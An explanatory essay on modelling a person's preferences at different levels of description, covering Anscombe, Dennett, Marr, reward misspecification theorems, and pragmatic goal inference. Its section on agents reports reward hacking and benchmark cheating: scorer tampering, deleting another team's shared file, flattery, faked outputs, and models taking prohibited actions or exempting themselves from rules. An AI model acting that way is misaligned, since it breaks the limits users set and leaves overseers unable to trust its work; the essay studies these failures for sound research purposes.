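# Modelling Human Preferences at Different Levels of Description

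## What it means to model a person's preferences

Modelling a person's preferences means building a description of them from which someone else, or a machine, can work out what they want. Economists build such descriptions to predict what people will buy. Psychologists and neuroscientists build them to explain why people eat, work or relapse into addiction. Artificial intelligence researchers build them because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value and act on it.

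A description of a person's preferences may cover only the words of a single request, or it may include the person's goals and beliefs, or even their bodily drives and brain chemistry. In ordinary circumstances, different kinds of description can fit the same person equally well. When circumstances change, they often imply different preferences, and assistants that rely on different descriptions will then act differently.

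### The parts of a model

A model of a person is a simplified account that predicts what the person will do in a given situation, or the odds of each possible action. A preference is a ranking of options that an observer attributes to the person as part of the model. The observer cannot see this ranking directly and has to infer it from behaviour. For example, if a colleague takes the stairs every morning, an observer might explain this by saying that she prefers the stairs to the lift, and use that preference to predict what she will do tomorrow.

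Other explanations would also fit her choice. She may prefer the lift but wrongly believe it is out of order, or she may only want to arrive quickly and misjudge how long the lift takes. To separate wants from mistakes, researchers split the model into two parts. A *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state or action. A *planner*, P, turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes any false beliefs, biases and errors that affect the choice. Together they predict the behaviour P(R).

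Suppose R is 3 for the stairs and 2 for the lift. If P always picks the option with the higher number, the colleague climbs every day. If P picks the lower one a tenth of the time, she takes the lift on about two of every twenty working days, though her preferences haven't changed. Now suppose the numbers are reversed, so that she prefers the lift, but P repeats whatever she did the day before. If she climbed on the first day, she climbs every day after that. This model fits a record of unbroken climbing exactly as well as the first one does. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, therefore has to start from an assumed planner.

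Models also differ in their *level of description*, which is how coarsely or finely they describe the person. A model might describe the person as someone who makes requests, as an agent with goals, or as a body. Changing the level changes both the numbers in R and what they are about, which might be cups of coffee, deadlines or the amount of caffeine in the blood.

### The man at the pump

Philosophers of action studied a closely related problem well before anyone tried to program a solution. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagined a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone else has contaminated the source with a slow, cumulative poison. The people in the house lead a state that is exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that better rulers will replace them, and has told the man at the pump everything.

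In an example from Anscombe's *Intention*, a man is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, replenishing a household's water supply, and poisoning the household. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay, reprints the passage, which gives further descriptions of the scene. Muscles with Latin names are contracting, and substances are forming in the man's nerve fibres. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery that looks like a face from one position, and the pump clicks in a noticeable rhythm. All of these descriptions are true at once. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) interprets the example as one action under a series of descriptions, much as a single desk can be both "my desk" and "the only brown thing in the room".

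Only some of the descriptions identify what the man is after. Anscombe's test was to ask "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. If we ask the man why he is beating out that rhythm, he may reply that he was not aware of doing so, and then the question does not apply. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is doing it to pump water. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* continues the chain: he pumps to replenish the supply, and each answer is often a further description of the same act. Anscombe used this chain to order the descriptions. Each one gives an intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and the last, poisoning the household, gives an intention with which he does all the others. She also thought that we can keep asking what a wanted thing is for until the person mentions some respect in which it is desirable.

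Anscombe's variation on the story matters more for inferring preferences, because the man's aim changes while his arm movements, the water and the deaths stay the same. In this version, he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that, given this reply, the poisoning is not intentional.

Anscombe supplied a condition that helps an observer tell the two men apart. A person who does one thing in order to bring about another cannot keep that intention while accepting that the first will not produce the second. If a messenger tells both men that the water is now clean, the would-be poisoner loses his reason for pumping, while the man doing his job still has his and carries on. Before the messenger arrives, an observer could not tell which man was pumping just by watching the pump handle, however long they watched.

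The observer can ask the person "Why?", and the answer is good evidence about what the person wants, but it can be wrong. Anscombe asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are merely by saying so. Speaks raises a related objection to her account, that a self-deceived person can act intentionally while holding false beliefs about why.

Descriptions that fail Anscombe's test are also useful. The man probably does not know that he is contracting any particular muscle, but if his arm cramps, the description in terms of muscles, rather than his views on the future government, will explain why he stopped pumping.

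### Stances and levels

Anscombe wanted to know which descriptions of an act capture an agent's intentions, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett was interested in how descriptions can be used to predict behavior. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three strategies that a person playing chess against a computer could use to predict its next move.

The first is the *physical stance*, in which the player predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is how one predicts that a computer without power will not reply. In principle the same method would predict every move of a game, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. In the *design stance*, the player ignores the physical details, assumes that each part performs its function, and finds the machine's reply by following the program's instructions by hand. The prediction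 fails if something breaks. In the *intentional stance*, the player also assumes that the design is good. The player works out the most rational move given the machine's goals, the rules of the game and the information the machine has, and expects the machine to make that move.

Each step away from physics lets the player ignore a great deal of detail but adds an assumption, first that nothing is broken and then that the design has no serious weaknesses. The exchange was already worthwhile in 1971, when Dennett observed that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Players could still predict a program's moves by treating it as a rational opponent.

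People treat one another the same way. When a prediction about someone fails, Dennett noted, we first revise our view of what the person knew (he must not have heard) or how much he cares about something, and only later question whether he is rational. In terms of reward functions and planners, we adjust the beliefs and wants before we conclude that the planner is faulty. Dennett acknowledged that this reasoning is circular, because we infer desires from actions by assuming beliefs, and infer beliefs from actions by assuming desires. He thought we ground these inferences in the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

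Dennett thought it misplaced to doubt whether a chess computer really wants to win, since the predictions are the same whatever we call the things we ascribe to it. The choice of stance is pragmatic, and one person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman without contradiction. He did not think this left beliefs and desires up to the observer. In a later essay, *True Believers*, he drew on two rival views, one that compares having a belief to having a virus, which is a plain internal fact, and one that compares it to having style. In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he says that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who adopts the predictive strategy can discern it and only the strategy's success can confirm it. He added that in degenerate cases, such as failures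 of rationality, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires a person has.

A second well-known scheme comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes and why (the computational level) from the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical parts that carry them out (the implementational level). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies all three to a shopper choosing a breakfast cereal, describing the choice as a weighing of costs and benefits, as a process that generates and compares options, and as activity in neural circuits. Marr's levels resemble Dennett's stances, but Kersten, West and Brook point out in *Leveling the Field* that each level answers a different type of question. Dennett offered his stances as alternative ways of predicting what the system will do next.

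A chess player who has found a stance that works can therefore ignore the other two, whereas Marr (1982), in *Vision*, held that the demands of every level must eventually be met. A description at Marr's top level, the computational level, also need not mention desires. For example, he described the retina as a device that filters an image in a mathematically exact way. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that explaining why a system computes one function and not another requires looking outside it, at the environment and the task.

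A coarser description can be better than a finer one because it can capture patterns that the finer one misses. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of an animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of those episodes and nothing else, but the explanation that the animal wants food does cover them. Somebody who modelled the animal purely as chemistry might predict each movement correctly and still miss what the movements had in common. Kersten and colleagues report that the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general version of this point. When a more abstract vocabulary could express a regularity that a lower-level one could not, he took that as evidence for a separate level of description.

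### The thermostat

Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, gives the example of a thermostat with one temperature sensor, one dial and one output, which turns on the furnace whenever the sensed temperature is below the dial setting. If the sensor is downstairs and the dial is set to 20 degrees, a generous observer could model the thermostat as an agent that wants the house to be at 20 degrees. This model predicts the thermostat's behavior well through an ordinary winter, when the furnace comes on during cold nights and runs longer if somebody leaves a door open.

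Suppose a thermostat with a sensor downstairs controls a house's furnace, and somebody blocks the vents that lead upstairs, so the bedrooms go cold. An agent that wanted the whole house to be warm would try to clear the vents. The thermostat runs the furnace until the sensor reaches 20 degrees, as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm.

The observer can repair the model by attributing that narrower want. But if someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor, the furnace stays off while the rest of the downstairs cools, so the observer has to narrow the want again, to the temperature of the sensor itself. If someone cuts the wire to the furnace, the thermostat keeps sending its signal, but the signal no longer reaches the furnace. The observer then has to say something like "the thermostat wants to raise its output signal whenever the input voltage is below the voltage set by the dial."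 A circuit diagram would give the same predictions, so the word "wants" no longer adds anything.

Each repair enlarges the model's *domain of validity*, the range of situations in which one can trust it, but also makes the model more concrete and less like a description of an agent. That loss matters to anyone trying to satisfy the thermostat's preferences. Under the first model, a helper should unblock the vents. Under the second, the vents don't matter. Under the third, the helper could satisfy the preferences completely by leaving the lamp on, even if the house were freezing.

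Steiner thinks human beings are like this too, with no single level of description that contains their true values. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the agent model fails unusually quickly for a thermostat. Dennett, whose discussion of thermostats is summarised in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, observed that the same simple device would regulate the water level if attached to a tank, or the speed if attached to a train. Such substitutions become harder as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, because it will detect changes in its surroundings and respond to them. A person in the house would notice the cold bedroom, look for the cause and clear the vent. "She wants the house warm" therefore still holds after many changes that would make the same statement about a thermostat fail. Dennett saw this as a difference of degree, with no sharp line between thermostats and us.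 That leaves open which changes would make the statement about her fail.

### Maya's coffee

At 3 p.m. Maya tells an assistant, "Get me a coffee." She has a report due at six. She sleeps badly after late coffee but gets headaches if she goes without it, and the café is shut.

The *literal reading* takes a person to want exactly what the words of an instruction say. On this reading, Maya wants a coffee, and the substitute is a coffee from somewhere else. A *goal-directed model* explains her actions by goals, beliefs and a way of choosing means. On this model, she wants to be alert enough to finish the report by six and still sleep tonight, and a cup of tea, which has less caffeine, might serve her better. A *physiological account* explains behaviour by bodily states, drives, and neural and chemical mechanisms. On this account, she asks for coffee because her body is used to caffeine and is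 running short of it, and a caffeine tablet would do.

These three models lead the assistant to act differently when the café is closed, just as the thermostat models differed when the vents were blocked. When the café is open, all three have the assistant get the same coffee from the same counter, so even a long record of successful coffee runs would give it no reason to prefer one model.

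## Why the literal meaning of one instruction is too small a model

The literal reading of "Get me a coffee" is a complete but very small model of Maya. Its reward function gives 1 to any outcome in which a coffee arrives and 0 to every other. Under its planner, Maya accepts and does whatever makes the coffee more likely to arrive. We can test this model by comparing its predictions with what she does.

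The model does well when the café is open at 3 p.m. The assistant brings a coffee and Maya drinks it. But if the only coffee on sale costs £200, the model predicts that she will pay, because the reward function doesn't include price. In fact, she would refuse. If a delivery robot knocks a man over on the way back, she would press stop, but the model predicts that she will let it carry on, because stopping it makes the coffee less likely. The model also implies that she doesn't care whether she gets a hot cup at five past three or a cold one at midnight, six hours after her report was due.

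The model has two faults. It has too few variables, leaving out money, the people on the pavement and the time of day. Its evidence also comes from a single situation, one sentence spoken on one afternoon. Fixing only one fault is not enough. Someone who adds price to the model still has to decide how many pounds a coffee is worth to Maya, and her sentence doesn't mention money. Someone who watches her order coffee on a hundred afternoons, but records only whether she got one, will see her refusal at £200 as a random exception to her wanting coffee.

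### Adding clauses to the wish

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that the problem remains even if we add conditions to the instruction, as in "get me a coffee for under £5, by half past three, without hurting anyone".

Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time until that outcome happens. In his example, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the user picks her out from a photograph and tells the device to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, quickly carrying her away from the centre.

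The user could add a clause against explosions, but then their mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also has a general safeguard, a Regret Button, and is set to make any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button.

According to Yudkowsky, the person making the wish doesn't think to forbid blowing up the building because a human rescuer never considers it. People's brains don't store the rule "do not blow up a building with my mother in it" either. People foresee that she would die, and object to that. Someone who writes clauses is therefore copying out the results of their own judgement one at a time, and would need a clause for every possible course of events to finish. The user also cares about much more than the mother's survival, including whether she is burned,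 whether the rescue traumatises her and, to a lesser extent, whether the family dog dies. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", though he accepted that a finite description could cover all of this and thought it would be long.

The story supports that conclusion only partly, because some of the damage comes from how strongly the device favours some outcomes over others. The device multiplies the ordinary odds of each outcome by the chance that it lets that outcome stand. Suppose that, without the device, a firefighter would carry the mother out one time in a hundred, she would fall from a window one time in a hundred, and an explosion would throw her clear one time in a million. If the user asks only that she end up outside, the device leaves the relative odds of these outcomes unchanged, and the explosion happens about once in 20,000 uses.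 If the device is instead a million times as likely to let the explosion stand as either of the others, because it throws her farthest, the explosion happens 98 per cent of the time.

The modest version of the wish therefore avoids the explosion almost entirely. But the mother is still as likely to leave through the window as with the firefighter, because the words fit both outcomes equally well. Leaving her survival out of the wish does harm even without a push towards extremes, and stronger optimisation makes the harm worse.

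A more recent objection is that today's AI systems, unlike the Outcome Pump, understand that nobody wants their mother blown up. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values, and that his point was about the complexity of what a system has to want. That is a fair account of the essay, but it limits what the essay can show about instructions. The standard for judging outcomes has to be complex, but the user doesn't have to write it all down. Yudkowsky himself allowed for a genie to whom one can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", because it already shares the user's standards. A short request can work if the listener supplies the rest, as people do in conversation, and acts on it.

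He also set aside genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. A vending machine asked for coffee can do little harm, whatever else it ignores. So the claim that no small wish is safe must be qualified by what the system can change.

### When leaving something out is costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out such conditions mathematically. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person cares about, each with a lowest possible value. The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint C, which also rises with every attribute, limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point a robot can get more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. The person gives the robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score on that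 goal until it reaches the best achievable score, or indefinitely if there is no limit.

They first proved that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute the goal omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the goal includes.

That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when it is a disaster. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the person is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the world moves far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. They proved that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete goal is dangerous, in the sense that the robot will eventually push the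 person's utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The main step of the proof starts from the state that scores highest on the robot's goal among the possible states worth at least u to the person. From there, the robot can raise its score further by taking a little from an attribute its goal omits and giving it to one its goal mentions. So the robot's best scores lie in states where the person's utility is below u.

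Suppose a delivery robot has 9 units to divide among speed, saving Maya's money and the safety of people on the pavement. Maya's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. She says, "Get me a coffee as fast as you can," and the robot maximises speed alone.

| Speed | Money | Safety | Robot's score (log of speed) | Maya's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.00 | 2.77 |
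| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.61 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 8.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.17 | −2.43 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | minus infinity |

The robot's score rises in every row. Maya gains until the split is even, then loses, and her losses have no limit as money and safety approach zero. Someone who checked on the robot only during the first two rows would conclude that the instruction worked. (The theorem defines utility for all real numbers, and logarithms exist only for positive ones, so this illustrates the result without being a strict case of it.)

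The curvature of Maya's utility matters. If her utility were the sum of the three amounts, every split of 9 would be worth 9 to her, and the robot could put everything into speed without making her worse off. The theorem's condition fails in that case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition that is easier to recognise. It requires that utility and resource use each add up separately across attributes, and that an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource. It also requires that the benefit per unit of resource never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually shrinks towards zero. Most things people want roughly meet this last requirement; for example, the tenth minute saved on a coffee run matters less than the first.

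The theorem also assumes that, in principle, more of whatever the goal mentions always earns a higher score. The original literal model of Maya gives 1 for a coffee and nothing extra for a faster one, so a robot could stop once the cup is on her desk. The danger returns if the robot keeps trying to make delivery more certain, or if the request includes words such as "as fast as you can".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to make an incomplete goal safe, which count against the claim that a wish is safe only if it contains a whole morality. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its current value, and its goal ranks the mentioned attributes as the person would, any gain in its score is a gain for the person. This is hard to do for a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. Alternatively, the person can revise the goal often, each time mentioning the attributes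 that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resource. In the table, Maya would ask for speed in the first row and stop the robot in the second, where all three attributes matter equally. This is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly she can respond. If it might wreck the pavement to save a fraction of a second, she can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

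Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which never cover every eventuality because people make mistakes, terms can be hard to enforce, and additional terms are costly to think through and draft. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on that work to argue that gaps in a robot's goal are fundamental, not merely a result of poor engineering. Human workers fill the gaps partly by weighing the consequences of acts that their community considers wrong, so a courier's contract doesn't need a clause against shoving pedestrians. The paper proposes building AI systems that can do the same, which would give Maya's robot a reason to avoid the pedestrian without any change to her instruction.

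The literal reading of her sentence also treats coffee as an end, when for her it is a means, and a longer list of attributes would not fix this. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that learns a reward function from human judgements about which states are better. If people rate a state highly because of what it is likely to lead to, the system can end up rewarding the state itself. In the paper's constructed example, even a slight confusion between means and ends produces severe misalignment once the system optimises what it has learned. The example proves that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does.

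### From a burning boat to a build cache

A machine can satisfy a written goal and still miss its purpose. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players also collect points along the way, and used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a spot where it could circle endlessly and pick up the same three power-ups. Its boat crashed into things, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored very well. The designers wanted a fast finish but rewarded the score because it was easier to measure, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Using the score as the reward caused no such problem in Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, because there is little else to do in that game.

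Current agents work with files, software and the internet, where they have many more options than a boat in a game. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated at 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 models at between 8.0 and 19.5 per cent. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are considerably uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

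The headline rates measure a wider problem than over-literal obedience, because Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That is close to the literal reading of Maya's request, since the agent did free up space. But an agent that tampers with a scorer satisfies the check without necessarily doing what the words ask, and an agent that crosses a boundary it has been told about is disobeying the words.

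In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan explains that a model rewarded during training for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task. The company wants the cheating rate very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 4.1 per cent, an agent with 25 chances a day would cheat about once a day.

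*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, produced higher rates. It plants opportunities to cheat in ten categories of work and weights each category equally. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, and 75 per cent or more for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated more than twice as often here as in Gray Swan's scenarios, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. CheatBench also counts flattering the user as cheating, though flattery has little to do with the wording of a task. The same research team noticed a closer match to the coffee case in an earlier project on freelance work, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, giving the client a picture that looks right but has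 no 3D model behind it.

These agents can also help test the wish argument, which predicts that a clause against one exploit will do little to prevent exploits nobody foresaw. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a benchmark designed around this question. It hides detectable exploits in computing tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, including prompts written as if nobody had foreseen the exploit.

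Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that short guardrails such as "Do your own work" are sometimes effective. An Outcome Pump could not use that phrase. When the phrase works on a model, it is because the model has already learned what people mean by it, which covers far more cases than the literal words do.

Anthropic found that prohibitions can backfire during training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes experiments in which a model learned to cheat in programming environments. Strict warnings against cheating led to far more deception and sabotage than prompts that allowed cheating. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn a general habit of breaking rules. The result is about training under faulty rewards, so it tells us little about what happens when Maya adds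 a clause to a request, but developers still cannot assume that an extra prohibition is harmless.

### When literal obedience is better

Someone who presses the coffee button on a vending machine wants the machine to take the instruction literally. A machine that dispensed camomile tea instead, to protect their sleep, would be a nuisance. Predictability matters a good deal to anyone who has to plan around a machine or combine it with others.

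Literal obedience is also easy to check, because anyone can see whether a coffee has arrived. To check whether an assistant served Maya's wider goals, someone would have to find out whether she finished the report and slept well, and then estimate what would have happened if she had drunk something else.

A literal assistant also presumes less about Maya. To bring tea instead, the assistant has to believe that she sleeps badly after late coffee, decide that tonight's sleep matters more than the drink she asked for, and assume that she hasn't already considered this. It could be wrong about any of these, and she might reasonably object even if it were right.

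Recent tests in Britain add some weight to this side. The UK AI Security Institute counted a model as cheating on its evaluations when it went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The automated monitor used to detect cheating could miss cases, so the rates are lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Stricter attention to the words would have prevented both. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that cheating did not track how capable a model was, so greater ability does not seem to solve the problem.

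These examples support taking limits literally, which is different from treating an instruction as everything a person wants. "Spend no more than £5" rules out the £200 coffee, whatever else the assistant believes about Maya. But if "Get me a coffee" is treated as her entire reward function, anything that ends with a coffee is allowed. Limits also help because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies only when some omitted attribute can fall a long way. A spending cap and a robot too slow to hurt anyone keep two of those attributes from falling far, which may be nearly enough for a coffee run. An agent with access to a company's files has many more ways to cause harm, and nobody can set a limit for each of them in advance.

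Even the literal reading needs some interpretation. A bag of beans and a cold half-cup left in the kitchen are both coffee, but Maya would accept neither. To rule them out, the assistant has to know what people usually mean when they ask for a coffee in the afternoon.

With the café shut, a cautious literal assistant would report the problem and wait. This does little harm and leaves the decision with Maya, but it uses up some of the three hours before her deadline. If she is in a meeting and cannot answer, the assistant has to decide whether tea would do, which it cannot work out from the words "Get me a coffee".

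## Inferring the goal behind an instruction

A colleague who found the café shut would probably know what to do. He has seen Maya at her desk since lunch with the report open, and he knows that people who ask for coffee at 3 p.m. often want to stay awake. She left all this out of her request because she could count on him to know it.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of conversation on this habit. He proposed that listeners expect a speaker to cooperate by following four maxims: give as much information as the listener needs (Quantity), be truthful (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener still assumes cooperation and looks for a meaning that would make the remark reasonable. Grice called such a meaning an implicature. If Maya says "I'm out of milk" to someone leaving for the shop,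 the remark has little to do with his trip unless she wants him to buy some. She can cancel the implicature without contradicting herself by adding that she has already ordered a delivery.

How much a speaker can leave out depends on what the listener already knows. Maeda, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, analysed 49 online pairs in which one partner saw a picture of two block towers and typed instructions for the other to build them. The same three towers recurred over twelve rounds. Instructors began with messages such as "two blocks placed horizontally side by side" and ended with "upside down U". References to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per round, while accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each pair invented its own names, so vocabulary increasingly differed between pairs. An assistant that joined a pair in the last round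 might not know what to build, even though the instruction would be short and look clear.

### A speaker and two listeners

The Rational Speech Acts model turns Grice's idea into arithmetic. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out as three equations, in which s is what the speaker might mean, u is what she says, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

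Literal listener: L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s)

Speaker: S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) − C(u)])

Pragmatic listener: L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

P(s) is the probability of meaning s before anyone speaks. T(u, s) is 1 if the words u are true of s and 0 if they are false, so the literal listener only rules out meanings that would make the words false. The speaker scores words by how well they would lead this listener to the right meaning, minus a penalty C(u) for saying them. A higher α makes her choose the highest-scoring words more reliably. The pragmatic listener infers which meaning would have led the speaker to choose these words.

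Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table, and the speaker can use one word to pick one out. All three objects are equally likely, all words take equal effort to say, and α is 1. On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object a probability of 50 per cent. If the speaker means the blue circle, "circle" would identify it for certain, while "blue" would do so only half the time, so she is twice as likely to say "circle" as "blue". If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" would each identify it half the time, so she is equally likely to say either.

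| Speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The two nonzero entries under "blue" are 1/2 for the square and 1/3 for the circle. Their ratio is 3 to 2, so the pragmatic listener gives the square a probability of 60 per cent and the circle 40 per cent. If α is 4, the speaker chooses more carefully and the square gets 89 per cent.

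Prior expectations can reverse the answer. If the listener initially gave the circle a 60 per cent chance and each square 20 per cent, then after hearing "blue" they would give the circle 67 per cent and the blue square 33 per cent. The speaker's choice of word still counts against the circle, which would have had 75 per cent if the listener had only ruled out the green square.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's equation amounts to multiplying truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to the maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. This basic version has no term for Relation, which matters a good deal for requests because what is relevant depends on what the speaker is trying to do.

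The inference also depends on what else the speaker could have said. Maya could have asked for "something with caffeine" but didn't, so a pragmatic listener might conclude that she wants coffee in particular. But she thought the café was open, so she had no reason to mention substitutes. A listener who ignores that belief will read too much into her choice of words.

### Putting a planner behind the words

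In the example with the blocks, the listener has to work out which object the speaker means. With a request, the listener has to work out a goal, and a goal affects what people do as well as what they say. If actions and words are related only through the goal, an observer can multiply the evidence:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

Suppose the assistant thinks Maya is equally likely to want to stay alert or to want a break. Someone who wanted a break would often fetch the coffee herself, so Maya's request is three times as likely if she wants to stay alert. She has also kept typing since she spoke, which is four times as likely if she wants to stay alert. The request alone would raise the probability that she wants to stay alert to 75 per cent, and the typing alone would raise it to 80 per cent. Together they raise it to 92 per cent.

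The observer needs a planner to calculate P(actions | goal). *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner, which makes worse mistakes less often. The simulated person plans for both herself and the assistant, carries out her own part, and sometimes speaks. When she speaks, the model selects a few important actions from the next few steps of her plan, and a language model puts them into a sentence. The assistant runs this process for every possible goal and compares the results with what it saw and heard. It then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain likely.

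Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the assistant learn only from the person's actions and words, even though the imagined plan also includes the assistant's part. If the assistant counted its own behaviour as evidence, then after standing still it would conclude that the person must want something it can't help with.

They tested the method on 30 problems in a grid world, where a person tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 problems in a simulated home. For comparison, they built literal assistants that used a language model to match the sentence to a command without considering the person's goal. Asked for a red key, the "naive" version chose any red key at random, and the "efficient" version chose the one easiest to get. A hundred people also judged the grid-world problems. In the results below, precision is the share of the chosen help that was correct, and recall is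 the share of the correct help that was chosen.

| Grid world | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions together | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Goal inferred from words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Goal inferred from actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Efficient literal assistant | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Naive literal assistant | – | 0.58 | 0.47 |
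| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The words-only version did much better than the literal assistants given the same sentence, so asking what goal would make someone say it was useful even without watching the person move. In one problem, the person asks for a single red key but needs two to reach her gem, and the full method fetches both. In the simulated home, she puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the full method brings three of each.

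The assistant could sometimes help without settling on a single goal. When a person asked it to unlock a red door and there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to both of the gems she might want. Maya's assistant could similarly bring something that would be useful to her under most of the plausible explanations of her request.

But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their assistant the complete list of possible goals, and it checked every one. It could work out that the person wanted the yellow gem, but not that she was tired of collecting gems. It also could not ask her questions.

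### From explicit planners to language models

*SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of inference to speech that is hard to hear. If a recording could be "tomato" or "potato" and the person is making a salad, the robot should fetch the tomato. In a simulated home, with noisy, accented and mispronounced instructions, the method found the right task 74 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for speech recognition followed by a language model and 80 per cent for people. Both systems used the same transcripts, so the whole improvement came from considering what the person was likely to be asking for.

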